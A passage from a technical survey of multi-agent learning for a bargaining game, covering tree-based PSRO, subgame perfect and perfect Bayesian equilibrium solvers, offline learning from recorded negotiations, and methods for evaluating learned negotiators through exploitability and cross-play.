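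PSRO with a table can reach 7 too, but only by training a third policy that combines the other two, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which player 1 picks one of two rounds of rock-paper-scissors for both players to play. Player 2 has three moves in each round, and a complete policy fixes a move for both rounds, so there are nine policies. PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 trials, even with exact best responses. With ten rounds to pick from, player 2 would have 59,049 policies, while a tree would need only 30 moves for player 2. The XDO algorithm mixes moves at every information state, and McAleer and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the number of iterations it takes grows at most in proportion to the number of information states.

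A tree also makes better use of each simulated game, because it can pool data from different pairs of strategies that face the same chance event. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2023) give an example in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. One pair of strategies plays ten games. Player 1 averages 97.5 in the six games where the chance event has one outcome and 93.5 in the four where it has the other. A table would record the overall average, 95.9. A second pair that faces the same event also plays ten games, and the first outcome occurs in five of them. That outcome therefore occurs in 11 of the 20 games, or 55%, so the tree's estimate for the first pair is 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

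The tree and the table both give estimates that are correct on average, but the tree's estimates use more data. If *c* combinations of strategies share the first step of a path, the error bound shrinks by a factor of √*c*, so four combinations halve it. In three small invented games, adding even one chance event to the model cut the estimation error sharply, and PSRO's regret was at least as low with a tree as with a table.

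### Outside offers and signals

In the version of the game that Konicki and colleagues use, players have private outside offers, which give them something worth tracking in a tree. An outside offer is high if it is worth more than 5 points to its owner and low otherwise. With each offer they make, players can truthfully reveal this signal or keep it private. If a player accepts in round ρ, each side's payoff is $\gamma^{\rho-1}$ times the value of its share. If someone walks away in round ρ, or the fifth and last round ends without a deal, each side gets its outside offer times $\gamma^{\rho}$.

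In the running instance, suppose player 1 is about to make the last offer, in round 5, with γ = 0.99. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose player 1 knows that player 2's values are (2, 1, 2). Player 1's outside offer is worth 1. Player 2's outside offer is worth 7, but player 1 believes it is worth 7 with probability 30% and 2 with probability 70%.

| Player 1 asks for | If player 2's outside offer is worth 2 | If it is worth 7 | Player 1's expected payoff |
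|---|---|---|---|
| both hats (6 and 8) | accepts | accepts | 5.76 |
| both hats and three other items (9 and 2) | accepts | refuses | 6.34 |

Player 1 therefore asks for the larger share. Player 2 refuses and collects 7 × 0.951 = 6.66. If player 2 had revealed a high signal in round 4, player 1 would have asked only for the hats, and player 2 would have got 7.68. Walking away in round 4 would have given player 2 only 6.72. Player 1 would also have gained from the revelation, getting 5.76 points instead of 0.95.

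Revealing a strong outside offer helps player 2 here because player 1 thinks such an offer is unlikely. If player 1 put the chance above about 37%, player 1 would do better with the safe request, and player 2 would get the hats deal without revealing anything. A player 2 with a weak outside offer would get the same deal, so it would do best not to reveal its offer. But if player 1 expects every player 2 with a strong offer to reveal it, player 1 can infer that a player 2 who reveals nothing has a weak one.

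The signal is also coarse. A player whose outside offer is worth 9 can only send the same high signal as a player whose offer is worth 6, and would have to walk away if player 1 offered 8 points in response.

### Trained policies as branches

A tree of every offer in this game would be far too large to build. In tree-exploiting PSRO, Konicki and colleagues keep a small tree in which most branches stand for trained policies, not single offers. Chance first draws a high or low signal for each player. Player 1 then chooses a policy, such as "the first network trained", and decides whether to reveal its signal. Player 2 does the same, and so on.

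When the program simulates a path through this small tree, the chosen network makes offers based on the player's full information state. It continues until the player reaches another decision point in the tree or the game ends. The tree therefore contains only the choice of network and the signals, and the networks handle the details of the bargaining.

If player 1 reveals their signal, player 2 can tell all four combinations of signals apart. If not, player 2 knows only their own signal, so each of their two decision points covers two of the four combinations.

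Each iteration trains a new policy for each player, as in ordinary PSRO, and the program has to decide where in the tree to offer it. Adding it everywhere would produce 3,000 to 4,000 decision points after only five iterations. Konicki and colleagues instead add it at no more than *M* decision points per player. For each candidate point $I$ they calculate a gain:

$$\Gamma(I) = r(I, \sigma^*)\,\big[\,U_j(\sigma^* \text{ with } \pi_j \text{ at } I \mid I) - U_j(\sigma^* \mid I)\,\big]$$

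Here $\sigma^*$ is the pair of strategies the new policy $\pi_j$ trained against, and $r(I, \sigma^*)$ is the probability of reaching $I$ when both players follow it. The bracket is player $j$'s expected gain from switching to the new policy at $I$.

Suppose play reaches one decision point in half of all games and the new policy adds 0.4 points there, for a gain $\Gamma$ of 0.2. Play reaches a second decision point in only 5% of games, but the new policy adds 3 points there, for a gain of 0.15. Play reaches a third in 20% of games, and the new policy loses a point there, for a gain of −0.2. The program picks a decision point at random with probability proportional to $e^{\Gamma}$, so the three probabilities are 38%, 36% and 26%. When gains are this small, the formula favors larger gains only slightly, and a decision point where the new policy does harm still has a fair chance of being picked.

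After adding the branches, the program simulates the new combinations, with a budget of 100 games per iteration, and updates the average payoffs at the ends of the paths. A larger *M* covers more of the game early on but leaves fewer simulated games for estimating each path.

### Solving the tree from the leaves up

With a tree, the meta-strategy solver can search for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a player would not carry out. Ignoring the discount, suppose both players have revealed low signals, and their outside offers are worth 1 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Player 1 can choose a modest policy, which leads to the hats deal, or a greedy one, in which player 1 asks for both hats and two other items. After the greedy request, player 2 can concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 4, or walk away, which leaves them with their outside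 offers of 1 and 2.

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses the modest policy because player 2 would walk away from the greedy one. Player 2 never has to carry out this threat, so it doesn't reduce player 2's payoff. But after a greedy request, player 2 would earn two points more by conceding than by walking away, so in the subgame perfect equilibrium player 1 is greedy and player 2 concedes.

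Konicki and colleagues compute such equilibria as follows.

1. The program finds every point where a subgame can start. The player who moves there must know exactly where in the tree they are, and no later decision point may mix situations inside the subgame with situations outside it.
2. It sorts the subgames by height, starting with those nearest the ends of the tree.
3. It solves the lowest subgames with an ordinary equilibrium solver and fixes the answers.
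4. It moves up one level and solves the larger subgames, leaving the fixed parts alone, and repeats this until it reaches the root.

The program never solves the same part twice, so its running time, excluding the time spent in the solver, grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Researchers adapt counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) as the solver. On each of many passes through the game, CFR updates a running total for each move at each decision point, recording how much more that move would have earned than the current strategy. On the next pass it chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. It returns the average strategy over all passes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a faster variant of CFR essentially solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with $3.16 \times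 10^{17}$ states. In a zero-sum game like this one, the average strategy is certain to approach a Nash equilibrium, but bargaining is not zero-sum, so researchers have to check the result.

Konicki and colleagues checked whether strategies were credible by measuring the worst regret in any subgame of their trees. In the bargaining trees, the leaves-up method left regrets about a thousand times smaller than ordinary CFR did, so ordinary CFR doesn't produce credible strategies on its own.

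### Do the tree and the credible threats help?

Konicki and colleagues ran 25 trials for each value of *M* and each choice of solver, with up to 30 iterations per trial. A trial stopped early if the new best responses gained no more than 0.1 points. They then measured regret in the full game, using either a Nash or a subgame perfect equilibrium of the tree as the final answer.

The tree did better than the table in every version, even at *M* = 1. Runs with a tree took at most 38 hours and 12 GB of memory, while runs with a table took up to 80 hours and 20 GB. The best settings were *M* = 4 and *M* = 8, which is consistent with the trade-off between covering the game and estimating each path.

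Evidence for training against subgame perfect equilibria is more mixed. Konicki and colleagues summed the regret from the fifth iteration on and compared the two training targets with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels 1,000 times and counts how often chance produces an advantage as large as the observed one.

| *M* | *p*, final answer a Nash equilibrium | *p*, final answer subgame perfect |
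|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.823 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 0.086 |

Subgame perfect targets clearly beat Nash targets in three of the ten comparisons, all at the two best values of *M*. Nash targets were slightly ahead in four of the others. With ten tests, an occasional low *p*-value is expected by chance, and none of these results meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. The advantage is plausible where the method works best, but the experiments need repeating.

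Their explanation, also tentative, is that an equilibrium of the small tree that rests on an empty threat may be easy to exploit in the full game, which would make it a poor training target. The modest and greedy policies above show how this could happen. If the target contains player 2's threat to walk away, player 1 always chooses the modest policy, and player 2's learner never trains against a greedy opponent. If the target is subgame perfect, player 2's learner faces greedy requests in every game. It can then learn to counter with the hats deal, which works because player 1 would rather take 6 points than an outside offer worth 1.

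All of these results concern regret. Konicki and colleagues don't report whether the negotiators also reached better deals.

### Beliefs after an unexpected offer

Subgame perfection is of limited use when signals stay hidden. If player 1 hasn't revealed a signal, player 2 doesn't know which of two situations they are in, so no subgame can start at that decision, and subgame perfection may not test whether a threat there is credible. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium covers these decisions by pairing the strategies with beliefs, which give, at every decision point, the probability of each situation the player could be in.

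Suppose now that player 1's outside offer is private and worth either 7 or 1. Both players know all the item values, and player 2's outside offer is worth 2. Player 1 makes the first offer. Player 2 can accept it or make one counteroffer, which player 1 can only accept or reject. The discount only breaks ties.

In one plan, a strong player 1 reveals the signal and asks for both hats and a ball, and player 2 accepts, for payoffs of 7 and 6. A weak player 1 stays silent and asks for one hat, and player 2 accepts, for 3 and 9.

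Now player 1 stays silent but asks for both hats and a ball. Neither a strong nor a weak player 1 was supposed to do this, so player 2 can't use Bayes's rule to infer which one it faces. Let $w$ be the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 being weak. Player 2 earns 6 by accepting. If it counters by offering player 1 one hat, it earns 9 if player 1 is weak and 2 if player 1 is strong, because a strong player 1 walks away. The expected payoff from countering is $9w + 2(1-w)$, which exceeds 6 when $w$ is above 4/7, or about 57%.

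The plan depends on this belief. If player 2 thinks the silent request probably comes from a weak player, player 2 counters, the weak player gets only 3, and nobody gains by departing from the plan. If player 2 thinks both kinds are equally likely, player 2 accepts. A weak player 1 would then gain by departing from the plan, because staying silent and asking for more would yield 7.

Game theorists disagree about how far to restrict such beliefs. Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, from 1982, requires them to be the limit of beliefs in a sequence of games in which players make every move with some probability. This is hard for a program to check. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2010) proposes a definition that is stricter than subgame perfect equilibrium and looser than sequential equilibrium. As usual, strategies must be optimal given the beliefs, and beliefs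 must follow Bayes's rule wherever it applies. It must also be possible to rank all the positions in the tree by plausibility, so that a move a player is expected to make leads to an equally plausible position and any other move leads to a less plausible one. At each decision point, players must give positive probability to only the most plausible positions.

This third condition is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who studied how a rational person should revise beliefs after a surprise. In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1 makes an unexpected move, and player 3 then has to act without seeing how player 2 responded. Player 3 must assume that player 2 did what the equilibrium prescribes, because one surprise is enough to explain the situation. But the condition doesn't determine what player 2 should believe in the bargaining example, because both explanations of the silent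 request involve exactly one surprise, so player 2 may rank either first.

### How PBE-CFR works

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* adapts CFR to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Bonanno defines it, in any two-player game tree. The algorithm, PBE-CFR, has five steps.

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all moves at every decision point, and equal beliefs in all the positions the player could be in.
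2. It goes through the whole tree and calculates what each move would earn from each possible position. It then averages these payoffs using the player's beliefs.
3. For each move, it adds the difference between this believed payoff and that of the current strategy to a running total. The next strategy chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals.
4. It rebuilds the plausibility ranking from the new strategies and updates the beliefs. Where the strategies can lead, it uses Bayes's rule. Elsewhere it splits the belief equally among the most plausible positions. Steps 2 to 4 repeat a fixed number of times.
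5. It averages the strategies over all passes and calculates the beliefs once more to match.

If player 2 has equal beliefs after the silent request, accepting earns 6 and countering earns 5.5. If player 2 currently does each half the time, the average is 5.75, so the running total for accepting rises by 0.25 and the one for countering falls by 0.25. On the next pass, player 2 always accepts.

Ordinary CFR would multiply both changes by the probability that chance and player 1 bring the game to this decision. If player 1 never makes the silent request, that probability is 0 and player 2's reply stops improving, which is how empty threats survive. PBE-CFR drops the multiplication, so it improves every reply, including those to offers nobody is expected to make.

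The equal split in step 4 also matters because it sets $w$ to one half after a silent request that player 1 never makes. Since one half is below 4/7, player 2 accepts and the plan in the example fails. Bonanno's definition allows the belief that would support the plan, but the algorithm doesn't choose it. When many equilibria depend on beliefs after unexpected moves, as they do in bargaining, PBE-CFR's rule favours some of them over others.

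### What is proved, and what happens in bargaining

The proof that PBE-CFR converges covers two-player zero-sum games. After *T* passes, the most a player could gain by changing the move at one decision point, given their beliefs, is at most

$$\frac{\Delta \cdot |A|}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs and |*A*| is the number of moves. With a ten-point range, four moves and 500 passes, this is about 1.8 points, so the guarantee is loose at the number of passes used in the experiments. In general-sum games such as bargaining, there is no proof that the gains shrink at all. The beliefs still meet the other two conditions, because the algorithm constructs them that way.

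The evidence for general-sum games comes from measurements on trees built from variants of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. The variants have random payoffs and hide the chance events from both players. Over about 1,200 trees of one variant, the largest gain available at any decision point averaged 0.0104 after 500 passes and 0.0073 after 5,000. Over about 800 trees of a larger variant, it fell from 0.0113 to 0.0096. Payoffs in these games are on the order of 10 points, so the strategies are very close to equilibrium. PBE-CFR took longer than ordinary CFR, but less than ten times as long. No comparable measurement exists for bargaining trees.

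The bargaining experiments instead tested PBE-CFR as the solver inside tree-exploiting PSRO, with ordinary CFR as the baseline. Over 25 trials, regret fell to about zero with both solvers, and the curves stayed close together. Nash targets did slightly better at *M* = 4, and perfect Bayesian targets did slightly better at *M* = 8. In a Goofspiel variant where player 2 can't see player 1's current move, perfect Bayesian targets mostly did better, though over only five trials.

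*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* attributes the difference to how little hidden information the bargaining trees contain. The only thing hidden from a player is the other player's signal, and only until the other player reveals it. At most decision points, the player therefore knows exactly where they are in the tree, and beliefs make no difference. In the Goofspiel variant, each new round adds another hidden move.

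The trees also leave out the most important private information in the game, the other player's values. Each of the five test settings had its own pool and pair of valuations, and these seem to have stayed the same from game to game, so a network could learn the opponent's values in training. In one setting the pool was five balls, each worth 2 points to both players, so no trade could benefit both. The trees in Konicki and colleagues' worked example also record which policy the other player chose, but a real negotiator sees only the resulting offers.

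Treating the valuations as hidden chance events in the tree would test beliefs properly, but the tree would grow much faster. The experiments also compare perfect Bayesian targets only with Nash targets. Subgame perfect targets had already outperformed Nash targets at *M* = 8, so it is still unclear whether beliefs add anything beyond credible threats in this game.

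## Can strategies be learned from recorded negotiations alone?

Every method described so far needs a simulator, because training involves playing millions of games and trying moves that nobody has made before. Deal or No Deal is easy to simulate because its rules fit into a short program. Most real negotiations have no simulator, but there may be records of past talks. For example, *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) describes back-and-forth bargaining in more than 25 million eBay listings. Offline learning means finding good strategies from a fixed set of records, without playing new games.

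### What the records leave out

Without a strategic opponent, a learner only needs records that cover a good policy. In a game, the records must cover more, because an equilibrium depends on what would have happened if a player had done something else. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives a small example in which player 1 chooses a row and wants a high number, while player 2 chooses a column and wants a low one.

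| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | not recorded | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is top left if the missing number is 0 and bottom right if it is 1. The records fit both games equally well, so no method can guarantee a summed regret below 0.25, however many records it has.

Cui and Du prove that the records must cover an equilibrium and every game in which one player follows it and the other does anything else. They call this condition unilateral concentration. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that the condition is circular, since checking it requires knowing the equilibrium. They instead require the records to cover deviations from a known reference policy, and they penalise players for deviating from that policy. Their method finds an equilibrium of the penalised game, which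 may differ from an equilibrium of the original game.

Bargaining records can't come close to meeting Cui and Du's condition. A set of 2,000 ten-turn games contains at most 20,000 moves, while even the basic game has trillions of information states.

### Copying past players, or replying to them

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded moves. Another method is to learn the best response to the recorded players. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how both can fail. Suppose the recorded players choose rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A policy that copies them loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The best response to them is to always play paper, which loses to scissors. In equilibrium, players choose each move a third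 of the time.

Copying can fail even when the recorded players were in equilibrium. Suppose that in every recorded game player 1 asks for both hats and player 2 accepts. The real player 2 would refuse a request for the whole pool, but the records contain no such request, so a copy of player 2 that matches them perfectly might still accept it and score 0.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, 2024) shows that matching the experts' payoffs is much easier than matching their regret. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some games, any method that only has records will have regret above a fixed amount, even with unlimited records. Letting the learner ask the experts what they would do in new situations removes this limit. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) finds that exact copying is safe if the recorded play reaches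 every possible situation, and that copying also works well if each expert's policy is the best one whatever the others do. Bargaining meets neither condition. It fails the second because the best response to a tough opponent differs from the best response to a soft one.

### Training inside a learned model

A program can also use the records to learn how the game works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, trained a neural network to predict the next state and the payoffs from the current state and a move. They then ran PSRO and CFR with the network in place of the simulator. Their guarantee of reaching an equilibrium holds only if the records include every move in every state.

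Without that coverage, the learner tends to favour moves whose payoffs the model overestimates, because it searches for the highest predicted payoff. In another example from Chen and colleagues, one player in rock-paper-scissors has an extra move that works exactly like rock, but the records only show it against scissors. The move seems to win every time, so a learner without caution always plays it and loses to paper.

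In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) trained a bargaining agent for eBay by having it negotiate with a model of human buyers and sellers built from recorded negotiations. People never offer $0, so the records didn't show how a seller would respond to such an offer. Green and Plunkett limited the agent to offers that were common in the records. This mostly works on eBay, where each side can make at most three offers, but in longer negotiations even common offers can lead to situations the records don't cover.

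The agent also has an easier goal than finding an equilibrium, because it only has to do well against people who behave as they did in the records. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) reports that simple strategies based on the agent buy more items at lower prices than human buyers, and sell more items at higher prices than human sellers. These results don't show how the strategies would do against people who adapted to them.

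### How COffeE-PSRO works

Nguyen and Wellman look for an equilibrium with COffeE-PSRO, short for Conservative Offline Exploration PSRO. It runs the PSRO loop inside a learned model but avoids strategies that depend on doubtful predictions.

The program starts by training four models on the same records. Where the records are plentiful, the models should make similar predictions, and where they are thin, the predictions should differ. The uncertainty $\rho$ of a move $a$ in state $s$ is the largest difference between any two models' predicted payoffs, added up over both players:

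$$\rho(s,a) = \max_{j,k} \sum_i \left| R_i^j(s,a) - R_i^k(s,a) \right|$$

Here $R_i^j$ is model $j$'s prediction of player $i$'s payoff. Suppose one model predicts payoffs of 5.9 and 8.1 for the hats deal, another predicts 6.1 and 8.0, and no two models are further apart. The uncertainty is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

When the program trains a new policy, it subtracts $\lambda\rho$ from the average predicted payoff. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, a hats deal with an average predicted payoff of 6 points for player 1 counts as 6 − 4 × 0.3 = 4.8. The penalty discourages the learner from relying on deals that the recordings cover poorly.

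The learner should also prefer policies whose possible counter-moves the records cover, since the program needs to know whether the opponent could gain by deviating. In a share $\alpha$ of the training games, the opponent therefore moves at random, and the learner receives only the penalty and no payoff. The full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\Big[\sum_t \bar R_i - \lambda\rho\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\Big[\sum_t \lambda\rho\Big],$$

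where $\bar R_i$ is the average predicted payoff and the target is the mixture chosen by the meta-strategy solver. The random games teach the learner to steer towards situations in which the models agree whatever the opponent does. The share $\alpha$ falls to zero over the first ten iterations.

The solver is a version of replicator dynamics that Nguyen and Wellman call robust replicator dynamics (R2D). It adapts an idea from Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, who calculate upper and lower bounds on each policy's payoff and look for the smallest worst-case regret. R2D takes the highest and lowest estimates among the four models as the bounds $\overline{u}$ and $\underline{u}$, and changes the probability of policy $s$ by

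$$\Delta\sigma_i(s) = \sigma_i(s)\Big[\big(\overline{u}_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - \underline{u}_i(\sigma)\big) - \big(\max_{s' \neq s}\overline{u}_i(s',\sigma_{-i}) - \underline{u}_i(s,\sigma_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

The first difference is the most a player could gain by switching from the current mixture to $s$. The second is the most the player could then regret having chosen $s$.

Suppose three models estimate that policy A earns 5 points and the fourth estimates 9, while all four estimate that policy B earns 6.5. A's average is 6, so ordinary replicator dynamics shifts probability to B. But choosing B loses 2.5 points if the fourth model is right, while choosing A loses 1.5 if the others are right. Starting from equal probabilities, the bracket is 3.25 − 1.5 = 1.75 for A and 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75 for B, so R2D shifts probability to A. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages policies with uncertain payoffs,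 but R2D can favour such a policy if avoiding it risks a larger loss. R2D has no proof of convergence.

### Results with 500 to 2,000 recorded games

Nguyen and Wellman tested the method on the bargaining game with γ = 0.99 and ten turns, using sets of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games. In some sets, both players moved at random. In the others, they played an equilibrium drawn anew for each game from five that ordinary PSRO had found with a simulator. Each method ran for 40 iterations, and the results are averages over ten runs, each with new records.

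The "model only" baseline is Li, Wang and colleagues' method, which runs PSRO in the learned model without penalties. The other baseline does the same, then replaces 20% of the resulting policy's moves with moves from a behaviour-cloned policy. Both train with ordinary replicator dynamics, and another column shows the model-only method trained with R2D instead. Every column uses ordinary replicator dynamics to pick the final strategies. The numbers are regrets in the real game, summed over both players.

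| Records | COffeE-PSRO with R2D | Model only | Model only with R2D | Model plus 20% imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random games | 4.23 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 random games | 2.40 | 3.74 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| 2,000 random games | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| 500 equilibrium games | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.71 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 equilibrium games | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.92 |
| 2,000 equilibrium games | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.92 |

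With the best result, 0.88, each player could gain about 0.44 points by switching strategies, or about 4% of the 10 points at stake for each player in the running instance. In Nguyen and Wellman's version, an average pool is worth about 17 points to each player, so the gain is about 2.5%. With 500 random games, each player could gain about 2 points whichever method produced the strategies.

With 2,000 equilibrium games, COffeE-PSRO has a regret of 0.88, compared with 1.40 for the model-only baseline (*p* = 0.04) and 1.92 for the version with imitation (*p* = 0.01). Part of the improvement may come from the solver alone, since using R2D lowers the model-only method's regret to 1.03, which is not clearly different from 0.88 (*p* = 0.27). The penalties matter more with 2,000 random games, where COffeE-PSRO has a regret of 1.66 and the model-only method with R2D has 2.24 (*p* = 0.01).

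With 500 random games, the baseline with imitation did better than COffeE-PSRO, at 3.85 against 4.23. The difference is slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.3, so it could be due to chance. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that with so few records it is hard to tell which of the models' predictions are reliable, so targeted caution does no better than staying close to recorded behaviour.

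Random games also contain few deals. In the running instance, a random player accepts one offer in 25, so about 31% of games end in a deal. Five hundred games would give the models only about 150 examples of a deal's payoff.

### Why copying several good equilibria can fail

Imitation made the results worse with equilibrium records, even though the recorded players were much better, because a mixture of equilibria may not be an equilibrium. With the tough, soft and firm policies from the discussion of PSRO, one equilibrium has both players firm, and another has player 1 tough and player 2 soft. If half the records come from each, a copy of player 1 is equally likely to be firm or tough, and a copy of player 2 is equally likely to be firm or soft. The copies choose separately, so all four combinations are equally likely, including the two that never occur in the records.

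| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm** | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| **Player 1 tough** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |

Player 1 averages 5.75 points but could get 7 by always being firm, and Player 2 averages 4.25 but could get 5 by always being soft. Their regrets sum to 2.0, compared with zero in both recorded equilibria. The copies fail to agree in a quarter of their games, which never happened in the records.

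Li, Wang and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in two-player poker, where imitation worked well on expert records and badly on random ones. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and mixing equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game always gives another equilibrium, so copying several experts doesn't cause this problem.

The results in the table fit this explanation, since the regret of the baseline with imitation stays at 1.92 when the number of equilibrium games doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. However, Nguyen and Wellman chose the 20% share using random records and kept it for the equilibrium records, where a smaller share might have worked better.

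### Why too much caution also hurts

A large penalty can make the learner give up good deals because they are rare in the records. Suppose the average prediction for player 1 is 6 points for the hats deal, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and 5 points for the equal split, with an uncertainty of 0.1. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalized values are 4.8 and 4.6, so player 1 prefers the hats deal. With $\lambda = 6$, they are 4.2 and 4.4, so player 1 prefers the equal split, which is worse for both players.

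Nguyen and Wellman found a similar trade-off. With 1,000 random games and R2D as both the training and the final solver, the lowest regret was 2.12, at $\lambda = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 6$, regret was between 3.43 and 3.75, worse than the 3.25 that the same solver reached without penalties. Stronger penalties made the models' payoff estimates more accurate for the strategies that training produced. But a program can estimate payoffs accurately by considering only familiar strategies, and it may then miss better ones.

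Green and Plunkett are more pessimistic about such penalties. They report that standard learning algorithms swing between maximising the payoff and minimising the penalty without settling. Nguyen and Wellman show that penalties can work in a short bargaining game, but they chose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ by measuring regret in the real game, which someone with only records couldn't do. Their records also include both players' private values, which records of real negotiations rarely contain.

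## How can learned negotiators be compared when no exact solution is known?

Nguyen and Wellman had a simulator, so they could check their strategies in the real game, but even those regrets are estimates. Exact regret requires the true best response, and finding it requires traversing the whole game tree. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed training a best response instead. They freeze the policy under test, train a new agent against it with reinforcement learning and search, and measure what the new agent earns. Nguyen and Wellman also used trained best responses. The estimated regret is how much more the new agent earns than the policy it replaces.

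### Why a low regret may only mean a weak attacker

Apart from sampling noise, this estimate can't be too high, because the player could have used the new agent's policy. But it can be too low. In the example from the first section, player 1 opens with one hat and one ball for an expected 3.71 points and has a true regret of 0.57. If the only improvement the new agent finds is to ask for both hats and a ball, which earns 4.00, the estimate is 0.29. If it finds nothing better than 3.71, the test detects no regret.

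Timbers and colleagues' method matched exact calculations in small games. In large games it learned to exploit strong agents, including one trained with AlphaZero. A policy that has survived a few attacks may therefore still have a weakness that a better attacker would find.

Attacking agents that search before each move takes an especially large amount of computation. If an attacker trains for a million ten-turn games against a negotiator that runs 200 simulations per move, the negotiator's moves alone take up to a billion simulations. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which studies the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, reduces this computation by training a network to imitate the search agent and attacking the imitation. The researchers expected the real agent to be harder to exploit, so the attacker's score is probably an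 upper bound on what a similar attacker would achieve against the real agent, though not on what a better attacker could achieve.

Researchers comparing several PSRO runs can save computation by pooling all the policies and looking for profitable switches only within the pool. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested this on a poker game small enough to compute exact best responses. Fictitious play had higher true regret than its competitors but lower regret within the pool. This can happen when one method's strategies expose another's weaknesses but not the other way round. Suppose a player using method A's solution could gain at most 3 points, by switching to a strategy that nobody has trained, while a player using method B's solution could gain at most 2 points, by switching to one of A's strategies. Within the pool,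 A has a regret of 0 and B has 2, so A looks better even though its true regret is higher.

Comparing PSRO runs raises a further problem, because the solver that chooses training opponents often also chooses the final strategies. Wang and colleagues found that several papers, including one from their own group, had compared solvers this way. They illustrate the problem with a zero-sum game with three strategies. Double oracle and fictitious play both start with strategy 1 and add strategy 3, so they have the same set of strategies. Double oracle uses the equilibrium of the game restricted to that set, in which both players play strategy 3, and its summed regret is 4. Fictitious play mixes the two strategies equally, and its summed regret is 3. On the next iteration, fictitious play adds no new strategy, but its regret falls to 2.73 because the weights have shifted.

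Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring every run with the same solver. The ideal solver would pick the mixture of a run's strategies with the lowest regret in the full game. That regret never rises as the run adds strategies, and it reaches zero exactly when the set of strategies contains an equilibrium. However, searching for this mixture requires computing many best responses, which is impractical in the full bargaining game.

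### Agents that bargain well only with their own copies

Suppose someone could calculate regret exactly. It still wouldn't show how an agent does against agents that learned elsewhere. Two runs of the same training method, with the same settings, may differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the random moves. One run may settle on player 1 being tough and player 2 soft, and the other on the reverse. With the tough and soft payoffs from the PSRO example, the results are:

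| | Run A's player 2 (soft) | Run B's player 2 (tough) |
|---|---|---|
| **Run A's player 1 (tough)** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Run B's player 1 (soft)** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |

Both runs have learned an equilibrium of the tough and soft game, with zero regret. When an agent from either run plays a copy of itself, it averages 6 points over the two seats. When agents from different runs meet, half their games end without a deal and each agent averages 3.5 points.

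*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists cross-play, which pairs agents from independent runs, as the way to detect such arbitrary conventions. A related effect occurs in simulated price competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained pairs of pricing programs that learned to keep prices high together. Pairs trained together could achieve over 80% of the extra profit available from full collusion. But programs from separate runs, paired after they had stopped learning, could earn less than they would have under ordinary competition.

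### The meta-game framework

*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zun Li and Michael Wellman, includes cross-play in the comparison. It treats each training method as a strategy in a larger game, the meta-game, in which each player picks a method, trains an agent with it and sends that agent to negotiate. The evaluation has five steps.

1. Train every method with several random seeds, ten in their experiment. Each run produces a policy for each seat.
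2. For each method, draw ten of its runs at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all. The method is now an even mixture of the ten draws.
3. Fill a table with the average payoff of each method against each method, assigning the seats at random.
4. Calculate the statistics of interest from the table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and report how much the statistics vary.

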